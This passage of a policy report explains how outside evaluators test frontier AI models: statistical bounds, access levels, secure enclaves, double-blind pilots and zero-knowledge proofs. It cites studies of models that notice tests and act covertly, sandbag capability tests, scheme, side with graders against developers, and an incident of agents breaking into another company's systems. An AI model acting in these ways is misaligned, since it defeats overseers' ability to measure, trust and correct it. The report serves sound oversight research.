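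Even under those fixed conditions, failures leave some doubt, and statistics can put a number on it. Suppose the model makes 60 independent attempts and none succeeds. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)^60. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

Under the statistical "rule of three", if n independent attempts all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n. For 60 attempts, that is 3/60, or 5 percent. If the rate were higher, at least one attempt would probably have succeeded.

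Whether 5 percent is reassuring depends on the danger. An attacker who can try only once, and would be caught after a failure, might not risk it. Someone who can run a model against a thousand companies overnight would readily accept a 5 percent success rate, since 100 attempts at that rate would succeed at least once more than 99 percent of the time. To lower the bound to 1 in 1,000, the evaluator would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

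The attempts also have to be independent, and in practice they often are not. Suppose the evaluator ran three attempts on each of the 20 networks. If the model tends to solve a network either every time or never, the test provides closer to 20 observations than 60, and the upper bound on the share of such networks that the model can break into rises to about 14 percent.

The calculation also applies only to the conditions tested. Better tools might raise the true success rate from 1 percent to 40 percent, and 60 failures with the old tools would be consistent with that. Running the old test 3,000 times would give the regulator a very precise estimate of the success rate with the old tools only. An evaluator can reduce this problem only by trying harder to bring out the ability, which often requires more than the model's outputs.

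### Three levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a common vocabulary for developers, evaluators and officials to describe what an evaluator gets. They distinguish between access to the model, information about it and time to test it, and combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it adds to the evidence | What it exposes |
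|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Inputs and outputs, including raw reasoning. Helpful-only versions, versions saved during training, and the power to switch safety filters off. Brief statements about data and internal tests, but fuller details of safeguards. At least 20 business days. | Finds obvious weaknesses and helps to tell a refusal from an inability. | Reasoning that a rival could train on, a version of the model that would help an attacker, and how the safeguards work. |
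| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks its words, token probabilities, the filters' responses, and a description of the developer's test methods. | A better estimate of the model's full ability, less random error and sharper tests of the safeguards. | The model's size and parts of its design, which an expert can work out from token probabilities. Ways around the safeguards. |
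| AL3 | The model's internal activity, retraining with the evaluator's own objective, a breakdown of the training data, the design of the developer's agent software, and full test reports. More than 20 business days. | Can reveal abilities and behaviour that question-and-answer tests miss, and lets the evaluator check the developer's own results. | Methods of choosing data, valuable software and, in the worst case, enough to reconstruct some of the weights. |

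Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on chosen examples. It is a powerful form of elicitation because a few examples of a task done well may bring out an ability that no prompt did. Token probabilities are the chances the model assigns to each possible next token. A black-box evaluator can estimate them only by asking the same question many times.

Charnock and colleagues use "black-box" loosely. Their lowest level of access includes the model's raw reasoning and versions saved partway through training. Ordinary customers see neither, and a developer could reasonably regard both as more than black-box access.

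The levels also combine two kinds of exposure, access to the model and information about how it was made, and a developer can partly substitute one for the other. A company that doesn't want to describe its methods could instead give evaluators deeper access to the model, so they can find out more themselves. But if evaluators were looking for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, a full account of the training data would not make up for having only black-box access.

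The developer can also grant deeper access without handing over the weights. Evaluators can send instructions to the model through an interface, work at the developer's offices, or run the test inside a secure enclave. Charnock and colleagues therefore think AL2 is clearly within reach of frontier developers already. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have granted parts of it by giving British and American government testers several versions of their safety filters and details of known weaknesses. AL3 was still experimental in January 2026, when Charnock and colleagues found no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods, which use the model's internal activity, on a closed model.

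### What the EU code means by "appropriate"

The EU code requires that evaluators have "adequate access to the model", including internal activity, token scores and written reasoning "as appropriate", but it does not name an access level. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether by best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but acknowledge that the code can be read in other ways.

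Because they match, AL1 may look safer for developers than it is. One of the code's recitals says signatories will often need methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A black-box test that finds nothing seldom does that, as the arithmetic shows, so a developer whose model is near a threshold would have trouble defending its use of AL1.

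The code's definition of best practice is also somewhat circular, because it means whatever providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. If every developer gives evaluators a week of access through a chat window, a developer can argue that this is what the industry accepts. Trade secrecy can limit access further, because the code lets developers consider the security risk of deeper access when they decide how much is adequate.

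### The case against relying on outputs

Before co-writing the taxonomy, Stephen Casper led a 2024 paper arguing that black-box access is not enough. At the time, most audits of leading systems used only questions and answers. Charnock and colleagues repeat the paper's main points. Evaluators can sample only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and their results depend heavily on their skill at elicitation. Black-box methods have also been unreliable at finding backdoors and jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model past its safeguards.

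Deeper access, such as to token probabilities, can reduce the number of queries an evaluator needs. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous one-token answer once in 10,000 times. An evaluator who can only sample would need about 30,000 queries for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. An evaluator with token probabilities can read the answer's probability, 0.0001, after one query. This helps less with a long intrusion task, where success depends on thousands of tokens and on how the target responds.

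A newer argument is that models increasingly notice when they are being tested. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, worked with OpenAI on an experiment with the model o3 and reports the results in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). When researchers removed passages in which o3 reasoned that it was being tested, the rate at which it acted covertly rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. Nobody can run this experiment with ordinary black-box access because it involves editing the model's reasoning.

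Reading a model's written reasoning isn't enough either. Anthropic examined the internal activity of a model called Mythos Preview and found unspoken signs that it suspected a test at a rate of 6.5 percent, while it wrote down such suspicions at a rate of 0.8 percent. An evaluator who saw only the text would have missed most of these signs.

Both results are about how a model chooses to behave, whereas a capability threshold is about what it can do. A model's choices can still distort a capability test if it recognises the test and deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that methods based on outputs alone largely failed to identify sandbagging models. Some methods that need deeper access did better, though none was fully reliable.

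### How much access buys

Few researchers have measured how much evidence an auditor gains from each extra piece of access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) did so in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained a small neural network to act as the auditor and varied how far it could see into a model, how many queries it could make, and how much computation it had, which they measured by the network's size. They ran every combination of these resources 64 times.

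The researchers tried three kinds of audit. In the fairness audit, the auditor estimated how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups of people, across 1,650 small models. More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor was reasonably large, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the difference can be calculated from the model's outputs. A regulator checking for discrimination can get most of what it needs by running more queries, and has little reason to demand access to the model's internals.

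Access mattered most when the auditor had to detect cheating by the developer. A dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditor by how reliably it ranked a dishonest answer as more suspicious than an honest one, with 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect ranking. When the auditor saw only the model's predictions, its score stayed at about 0.5 however many queries it made. The auditor's score rose when it could see the raw scores behind each prediction, and rose further when it could see the layers inside the model. The setting was artificial, with small models that sorted inputs into two classes, but regulators face the same problem. An official who tests a model over the internet has no independent way to know that the answers come from the model the company plans to sell.

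The last audit looked for lies by four large open models, and transcripts and internal access could partly replace each other. With 3,000 transcripts and no internal access, the auditor scored 0.90 on average. With only 100 transcripts and access to the layer closest to the output, it scored 0.92, and with that layer and 3,000 transcripts it scored 0.98. Access to deeper layers added almost nothing. A developer could therefore have given the auditor most of the benefit by exposing one layer and keeping the rest of the model private.

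The auditor's score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies it had not seen in training, even with full access and all the data. For one kind of lie, it dropped to chance for two of the models. Deeper access sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the auditor learned details specific to one kind of lie. These results are a reason to doubt that access to internal activity exposes deception in general.

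None of the three audits tested a dangerous ability, and "access" in the study meant reading a model's internal activity, not retraining it, so the study can't show how much fine-tuning would improve a test like Larkfield's. It does suggest that regulators should decide what they want to know before they ask for access. A successful intrusion is visible in the outputs, as a fairness gap is, so extra attempts and better tools may help the evaluator more than a view of the internal layers. If the evaluator suspects that the model or its developer is hiding something, extra attempts are unlikely to show whether that is true.

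### When outputs are enough

Black-box testing is enough for any decision that depends on the model succeeding at a task. If Larkfield's model breaks into a well-defended network during the test, the regulator can require stronger safeguards without learning anything about architecture or data. Charnock and colleagues also consider their lowest level of access suitable for minor updates and for new models that pose little risk.

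Outside testing can also be enough when the likely attacker has no better access than the evaluator. The EU code implies this, since its standard for elicitation is to match the people who might misuse the model. A criminal who rents Larkfield's model through its website can write prompts and attach tools, but can't see its internal activity. A skilled evaluator with the same access and more patience can get a fair idea of what that criminal might achieve. But someone who stole the weights could retrain the model to remove its refusals and improve it at hacking, and a customer could do some of the same if Larkfield sold fine-tuning as a service. To judge those dangers, the evaluator must also be able to fine-tune the model.

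How far a model falls short of the threshold also matters. If it can't complete the easy first steps of an intrusion with good tools and generous time, better elicitation is less likely to enable it to complete the whole attack. A model that finishes nine steps out of ten calls for much more caution, since a small improvement in the tools could enable it to complete the last one.

Outside testers with no more access than a good customer can still contribute by using different methods. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes assessments in which outside parties choose their own tests to check the developer's conclusions. Such tests can reveal problems that the developer's own staff, even with full access, never thought to look for.

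Some elicitation takes more resources than outsiders have, whatever their access to the model. OpenAI describes large worst-case experiments that need equipment and skills rarely found outside the major laboratories. It asked outside assessors to review its methods and evidence for these experiments instead of running the tests themselves, and it acted on the gaps they found. But such a review requires assessors to read a description of how OpenAI brought out the model's abilities, which is the kind of information black-box testing was supposed to keep secret.

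### Looking at the training run

Most outside testing is done on models that are nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) proposes that outsiders also examine how a model developed during training. The main concern is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals while hiding its intentions or abilities. A scheming model would escape detection if it was careful about when to misbehave and nobody could follow its reasoning. Apollo Research thinks both might be true of a finished model but not of an earlier version, whose reasoning could still be easy to read. It says it is very uncertain about this, and nobody has yet caught a fully scheming model outside an experiment.

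Some evidence suggests that testing earlier versions of a model can reveal things that testing only the last one would miss. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes an Apollo Research study of versions saved during an o3 training run that included no safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an early version sided with its grader against the developer's wishes 40 percent of the time, and a late version did so 87 percent of the time. An evaluator with only the late version would have seen the high rate but not that it had risen during training.

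Apollo Research judges each of the proposal's three tiers by how hard the developer's information is to contain. Some information is diffuse, or valuable only in bulk, like training data. A developer can protect it by keeping the work on its own machines and limiting how much data leaves them. Other information is concentrated, like the main idea behind a new algorithm, which may fit in two sentences. Network controls can't contain it because an evaluator can simply remember it.

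In **checkpoint evaluations**, evaluators test versions of the model saved during training (checkpoints) without seeing the data or the algorithms. In the simplest form, they send their tests to the developer, who runs them and returns the results. They learn more if they can query the checkpoints directly and follow up on what they find. They need to read a great deal of raw reasoning, which rivals could use to train a model, so the risk of leaking trade secrets is spread across all of that text. Apollo Research thinks developers should try the simplest form right away.

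In a **data inspection**, evaluators examine the example answers, practice tasks and reward signals used to train the model, along with records of its attempts at the tasks. This is the only tier that can establish whether training rewarded the model for deceiving its trainers. It is also the most sensitive, because evaluators can't interpret the records without knowing how the training algorithm works, and few people have that knowledge. Developers could limit the exposure by sharing only the data from between two neighbouring checkpoints or from an old training run, or by searching the data on the evaluators' behalf and returning scores. They would have to rely on confidentiality agreements to protect whatever is still exposed.

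In a **process review**, the developer logs what its staff noticed during training and how they responded. If the model wrote something alarming and the staff trained it on more agreeable reasoning, that might fix the problem or merely teach the model to hide it. Each correction may be sensible, but a long series of them could have the same effect as deliberately training the model to look good. Apollo Research expects process reviews to pose less risk to intellectual property than data inspections, because the developer could redact the log. But because the developer both writes and redacts the log, it is also the easiest of the three to make look better than the truth.

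These assessments could run alongside training, so they need not delay a release. Apollo Research has a stake in the idea because it plans to conduct them itself, but the gap it describes is real. When outside researchers reviewed an incident in August 2026 in which OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, the agreed scope left out how the behaviour had arisen during training.

Training-run assessments go well beyond a strictly capability-based regime, because they mostly examine what a model tends to do, while Larkfield's threshold concerns only what it can do. But a capability test works only if the model performs as well as it can. A regulator who has reason to doubt that would need something like a checkpoint evaluation to interpret a low score.

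### How outputs leak what the developer wants to keep

Rivals, as well as honest testers, can learn from a model's outputs, through distillation. A company that trains its own model on a stronger model's replies gets examples of good answers that would otherwise have taken money and expertise to produce, without seeing the stronger model's weights, architecture or training data. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) points out that the technique is widely used and legitimate, and that developers distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of the terms of use.

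In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. By September it was accusing seven laboratories, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The same month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory (2026). They estimate that the six had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and had shortened their development times and cut their costs significantly. The agencies also describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy, but a token count alone can't support that claim.

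Much of the copying targets reasoning, because a student model learns more from each example when it sees the written steps as well as the final answer. The developers of leading models therefore tend to hide the raw reasoning from customers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort to extract this hidden text, first seen in early July 2026. The operators obtained it by manipulating their exchanges with the models, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering its databases. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, though CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for this.

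Evaluators want to see a model's raw reasoning, which can show whether the model failed a task because it was unable, refused, or suspected a test. Apollo Research counts this as part of the minimum access evaluators should have, and Charnock and colleagues put it in their lowest access level. OpenAI and Anthropic have good reason not to publish raw reasoning, since it could be used to distill their models. That reason is much weaker for withholding it from a vetted evaluator, because distillation takes bulk data and an evaluator can read thousands of transcripts on the developer's machines without taking copies away.

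Defences against copying obstruct evaluators who have no arrangement with the developer. If each of the 3,000 attempts needed to bring the upper bound down to 1 in 1,000 took 100 exchanges with the model, the test would need 300,000 exchanges. The fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's February report averaged fewer than 700 each, so an honest evaluator using a single account would look far more suspicious than the copiers did. Charnock and colleagues note that the limits on ordinary accounts can already keep evaluators from collecting enough results to be statistically meaningful. To get a tight bound, an evaluator therefore needs the developer to lift those limits, even for a test that looks only at outputs.

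## Testing a secret model with secret questions in a secure enclave

Even when a developer lifts its usage limits for an outside evaluator, every question reaches the developer's servers in plain text. The evaluator might spend months building its 20 practice networks, and a single test through Larkfield's interface could give Larkfield copies of them all. The evaluator could run the model on its own computers instead, but then Larkfield would have to hand over the weights. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights so that it could keep its benchmark secret.

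Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem, because each side needs something that the other wants to keep private. Evaluators worry partly that their questions will accidentally end up in training data. Trask and colleagues cite research that found signs of such leakage in about half of 31 models. Developers would also rather score low on tests for dangerous abilities, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer who knew the tasks could train its model to underperform on them. Questions about weapons may also contain material a government doesn't want any company to see.

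The usual solution is a contract in which the developer promises not to log the questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that such arrangements have long kept test questions confidential. But the evaluator can't check that the developer has kept its promise. *TRUCE* (2024) considers another solution, giving both the model and the questions to a neutral third party, though both sides would have to trust that party and its security. A secure enclave replaces some of this trust in people with trust in hardware.

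### How an enclave hides data and identifies its software

A secure enclave protects customers who run programs on rented computers. Without one, the company renting out the computers can normally read whatever customers store in memory. It can also run a different program from the one a customer asked for and send back false results.

The processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a new key that it creates each time the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. The key stays in dedicated hardware that no software can read, so an operator who inspected the memory would find only scrambled data.

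The processor uses a second key to show which software is running. During manufacture, the chipmaker burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives this private key from them. The chip signs messages with the key, and anyone can check the signatures with a matching public key, which the chipmaker certifies as belonging to a genuine chip.

The signed message is the attestation report. It contains hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from each layer of software as it loads. Changing a single character of a program changes its hash. A user compares the hashes with the expected ones and sends data only if they all match. The user supplies a fresh random number for the report to include, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The report also contains a temporary public key, and data encrypted with that key can be read only inside that enclave.

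A hash identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does. Outsiders can establish that only if they read the source code, build the program themselves and get exactly the same hash. They also need to check that the software can't undermine the protection. In an example from Trask and colleagues, an administrator who has left remote login switched on could change the code after the chip has signed the report. Enclaves therefore run modified operating systems with remote login, keyboard and screen disabled.

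Users still have to trust the chipmaker, whose lowest-level software is closed. Trask and colleagues argue that the chipmaker and the cloud operator would have to collude to break the guarantees. But outsiders have defeated earlier enclaves, for example with side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing. *Attestable Audits* (2025) notes that because attestation covers the enclave's software image, users can reject versions with known flaws.

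### Why one user's protection does not protect two

An enclave protects its user from the owner of the computer. A double-blind evaluation has two users, and each needs protection from the other.

If the two parties can agree on a program, the solution is simple. Trask and colleagues illustrate it with the millionaires' problem, in which two people want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. They choose a short open-source program that takes two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. Each person reads the program, checks the attestation report and then sends in their number.

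This works because both millionaires can read all of the code. But Larkfield's inference code, which runs the model, and the evaluator's grading code may both contain trade secrets, so neither side wants to show its code to the other. Approving code without reading it would be reckless, because the code could copy the questions or the weights out of the enclave.

The proposed solution is to restrict which functions unread code may call. Every program is built from smaller functions, and at some level these are too basic to be secret. Inference code is largely arithmetic on big arrays of numbers, which developers can do with public libraries such as PyTorch. Larkfield's secret is how it arranges these operations. Larkfield can therefore redact the sensitive passages, while a tool called syft-restrict confirms that they call only functions on an agreed list. The list would allow adding two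 arrays but not opening a network connection. The evaluator can redact its own code in the same way, with a list that also excludes functions that could reveal the model.

The list doesn't fully solve the problem, because some result still has to leave the enclave. If Larkfield receives detailed results, its hidden code could use them to leak some of the questions, so the two sides should keep the results short and agree on their format in advance. The list also doesn't control what the hidden code computes, only where data can go. Larkfield could weaken its model during the test using only permitted arithmetic, and the evaluator would see just a low score.

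### A double-blind evaluation step by step

Trask and colleagues describe a procedure that uses PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined. For Larkfield, it would go as follows.

1. Larkfield and the evaluator agree to run the test, and one of them rents a machine with an enclave. The only special power this gives the renter is to switch the machine off.
2. Each side requests an attestation report and checks it independently.
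3. If the two programs have to fit together, each side uploads a mock version of its secret, such as a few invented questions, so that the other can write and test its code.
4. Larkfield uploads the weights and its inference code over an encrypted connection, and the evaluator does the same with its questions and grading code. Either side may redact its code.
5. Each side reads what the other has left visible, checks that the redacted passages keep to the list, and approves or refuses. Nothing runs until both have approved.
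6. The enclave runs the model on the questions. The evaluator's code can grade the answers inside the enclave, or the evaluator's staff can grade them afterwards.
7. The enclave releases the result to whichever side, or sides, the parties chose when they submitted their code. The renter then shuts it down.

The procedure is best suited to question-and-answer tests. An intrusion test would be harder, because an enclave that can't open outside connections would also have to contain the practice networks. Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could make cybersecurity tests safer, because the enclave would halt if a model altered its test software. But the attestation reports they describe record software as it loads, and their example of remote login shows that a later change could go unnoticed. Halting the model would therefore require continuous checks.

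### The 2024 trial and the 2026 pilot

OpenMined first tried the approach in 2024 with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, as a stand-in for the secret model, and the institute supplied five rows of a public biology dataset as a stand-in for the secret questions. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the trial was a rehearsal for tests in which both the model and the questions would need to be private.

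Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The evaluator could see the model's whole architecture, which no developer of a frontier model would accept.

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind, OpenMined, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, the benchmark organisation MLCommons and the auditing institute AVERI announced two double-blind evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These were the first tests with real secrets on both sides. The model ran on a single Nvidia H100 graphics processor (GPU) in Google's cloud, and an Intel processor encrypted the rest of the machine's memory.

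AVERI tested the model with prompts that no model had processed before, taken from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons's safety benchmark. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators could not see the weights and that Google could not see the prompts or the responses.

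AVERI alone decrypted and graded the model's responses, then gave Google a confidential report, according to MINT Research. The partners published the method but no score, so the public learned nothing about how safe the model was. MINT Research also reports that Miles Brundage, who heads AVERI, said AVERI took no compensation for the work.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5 percent, but they cite Nvidia's 2023 figures and report no measurement from the pilot. They found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck, much as in 2024. They would like attestation to become as simple as the padlock icon in a web browser, which lets people rely on encryption without reading certificates.

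The pilot showed that two organisations were willing to put real secrets into the same enclave, which a test using GPT-2 and five public questions could not show. It was a modest test of a frontier model. When Flash-Lite became generally available in July 2025, Google described it as the fastest and cheapest model in the Gemini 2.5 family, so by August 2026 it was far from the most capable. The prompts were also used to measure whether the model gave harmful answers rather than what it could do, so a refusal was a good result.

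### What AVERI had to take on trust

Running Gemini entirely on open-source components would have taken Google more engineering work than the project allowed, so some proprietary code remained. The evaluators could neither inspect that code nor confirm that it kept to the list. AVERI knew and accepted this. The pilot therefore did not fully test the restriction on unread code, which is central to the design.

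Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash. Google publishes the system's source code and reference hashes, but each build uses private signing keys that outsiders don't have. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

An enclave is supposed to protect users from the cloud operator. In the pilot, Google ran the cloud, owned the model, vouched for the attestation report and supplied the code that nobody else could inspect, so AVERI's protection from Google depended partly on Google. There is no sign that Google abused its position, but a regulator couldn't rely on this arrangement with a developer it suspected of cheating. The 2024 trial was better in this respect because it ran on Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft and Nvidia handled the attestation, and neither company owned the model or the questions.

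The pilot was also small. Its GPU had 80 gigabytes of memory, and a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such GPUs just to hold its weights. Trask and colleagues note that frontier models are growing beyond that size, and plan to move to clusters of many machines with encrypted connections between them. But the team that ran the 2024 trial warned that larger clusters create new side channels, because the timing of messages between GPUs can reveal something about a model's design.

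Enclaves also tie the test to particular hardware. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that this kind of attestation depends on certain GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. A developer that serves its model on those chips would have to move it to other hardware for the test.

The US government has begun to support this work. In March 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, signed a research agreement with OpenMined to study evaluations in which the model, data or benchmark must stay confidential. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the results will inform voluntary standards. The announcement names no developer that has agreed to take part. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still described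 a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what organisations have deployed.

### Looking inside the model without taking it away

The pilot protected a test that needed only prompts and responses. Enclaves might be more valuable for tests that require deeper access, which developers seldom grant, such as reading a model's internal activity to see whether it is hiding an ability. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) examines how evaluators could run such tests remotely and securely.

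*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* develops the idea into a "glass-box" design. The model runs in an enclave, and the evaluator sends requests through a standard interface. The evaluator can request measurements of internal activity, for example, but not the weights. A second layer of controls inspects and limits what leaves the enclave. The paper describes the enclave hardware as ready for production use, but at the time of writing nobody had built and tested the evaluation layer.

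Limiting how much data the evaluator can take away protects the weights well. If Larkfield's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and the limit is 1 gigabyte, even a dishonest evaluator could directly copy at most 0.1 percent of them. But as with training-run assessments, the limit can't stop an evaluator from remembering a design idea that the measurements reveal.

Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has since tried part of the design. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes how the think tank ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave spanning eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. A tool called vllm-lens copied out the model's internal activity as it ran. McCann-Sayles and Verma both work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform.

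Encryption slowed these tests by 33 to 38 percent, compared with about 5 to 7 percent for ordinary use. Most of the difference arose because vllm-lens makes the processor and the GPU exchange many more messages, and the system has to encrypt each one. Normally the GPU replays a recorded sequence of operations for each token, but vllm-lens has to turn the recording off so that it can copy data between steps.

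These percentages understate the full slowdown because they compare encrypted and unencrypted runs that both used the slow mode. In the detailed timings, an ordinary unencrypted run took 0.445 seconds, while an encrypted run with the tool took 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long. That is tolerable for an evaluation of a few thousand transcripts. The trial also shows that enclaves can already hold models far too large for the pilot's single GPU.

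### Proving a result without an enclave

A zero-knowledge proof offers similar assurance without special hardware. A developer can use one to prove, for example, that a particular model gave a particular answer to a question, without revealing the model's weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the two parts of such a proof. The developer first commits to a model by publishing a fingerprint of its weights. The developer can't later substitute different weights that match the fingerprint, and nobody can work out the weights from the fingerprint. Each answer then comes with a proof that the committed weights produced it.

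Checking a proof is much quicker than running the model again because random checks can expose a false calculation. Suppose someone claims that 4,817 × 6,293 = 30,313,381. A checker can choose a divisor, say 97, after hearing the claim. The two factors leave remainders of 64 and 85. The product of these remainders, 5,440, leaves a remainder of 8, and so does 30,313,381. If the claimed answer had been 10 too high, its remainder would have been 18, and the checker would have caught the error without doing the full multiplication. Some wrong answers would pass this one check, but proof systems use far larger numbers to make that extremely unlikely. They apply the same principle to all the operations in a model at once, and zero-knowledge systems also hide the numbers involved.

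To prove a score, the developer has to prove what the model answered to every question. Anyone who can see the answers can then grade them, or the developer can also prove that the grading was done correctly.

Producing the proofs used to be impractically slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that proving a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model takes close to 15 minutes. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, produces proofs for a 400-billion-parameter model at about 110 tokens a second. According to Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026), the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. Checking a FlashProve proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) and Song's FlashProve-Next make different tradeoffs.

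| System | Model | Cost of proving | Hides the weights? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 70 to 95 times the normal GPU time | Yes | Covers 1,024 tokens at a time and by default checks only one output token |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds, or 6.4 cents, for 4,096 tokens; 41 to 50 times the normal time | No | Repeated proofs would gradually reveal secret weights |
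| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion parameters | About 450 seconds of GPU time for one proof | Intended, but the security argument for this version is unfinished | Checks only a random sample of the calculation |

The multiples for FlashProve and Sable have different baselines, so they don't show which system is more efficient.

Price alone would not rule out a large test. Suppose the evaluator wants proofs of 3,000 attempts and each fits into 16,384 tokens, the longest sequence Solberg measured. Sable takes 398 seconds to prove a sequence of that length, so the whole test would take about 14 days on one GPU and cost roughly $830 at the same hourly rate. These figures are for a model much smaller than frontier models. The bigger problem is that, by Solberg's estimate, a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, which is fewer than seven such tests. FlashProve hides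 the weights, but an intrusion attempt with many commands and replies would soon exceed 1,024 tokens.

FlashProve and Sable also prove a slightly different calculation from the one customers use. Proofs need exact whole numbers, but commercial systems use rounded decimals, whose results can vary with the hardware and with how the server groups requests. FlashProve and Sable therefore convert the model into a whole-number version. On one set of text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely next token as the original 86.3 percent of the time. Its versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on standard benchmarks. That might be close enough for a model far below a threshold, but the proven score would still be the converted version's.

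Song avoids the conversion by checking samples of the original calculation within a rounding tolerance. With the default settings, a dishonest provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Stricter settings need more samples, and reducing the share a provider could skip from half to a tenth makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work.

Even a perfect proof system would keep only the model secret, not the questions, because the developer sees the questions when it runs the model to produce the proof. An evaluator with secret questions would still need an enclave, or would have to accept that each question can be used only once.

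### Which model, whose test and who may act

Attestation identifies the software in the enclave, but Larkfield chooses which weights to upload, and they could differ from those in its commercial service. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version of a model an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its design. A fingerprint of the weights would be harder to fake, provided Larkfield also had to prove that its commercial service used weights with the same fingerprint. FlashProve could eventually provide such proofs, which Constantin lists among its possible uses. But matching fingerprints would not verify the rest of the product, such as its tools and filters.

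Secrecy also makes it harder to judge whether the test is any good. A practice network might be impossible to enter because of a fault, or the grading code might count correct answers as failures. Larkfield would normally find such mistakes by reading the questions and transcripts, but a double-blind test hides both from it. The evaluator could let another expert body review the questions, or show them to Larkfield after retiring them. MLCommons already plans to rotate its prompts in and out of use. The evaluator also can't use attestation to confirm that Larkfield supplied a helpful-only version or that the model didn't deliberately do badly.

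The software lets the parties choose who receives the result, and their contract or the law governs that choice. In the pilot, Google received AVERI's confidential report and the public received no score. If a double-blind test showed that Larkfield's model had crossed the cyberattack threshold, the regulator would learn of it only if Larkfield or the evaluator had agreed to report it or was legally required to. The regulator would need separate legal authority to delay the model's release.

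## What developers give governments in confidence

A secure enclave can keep a developer's secrets from everybody, including the government. Most governments use a simpler arrangement, in which the developer gives information to officials who promise not to pass it on. The officials can read a full test report, ask how the developer's staff brought out the model's abilities, and test the model themselves, while rivals and the public learn nothing. Whether Larkfield can safely agree depends on what would happen if somebody requested the documents from the government or an official leaked them.

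### The laws behind the promise

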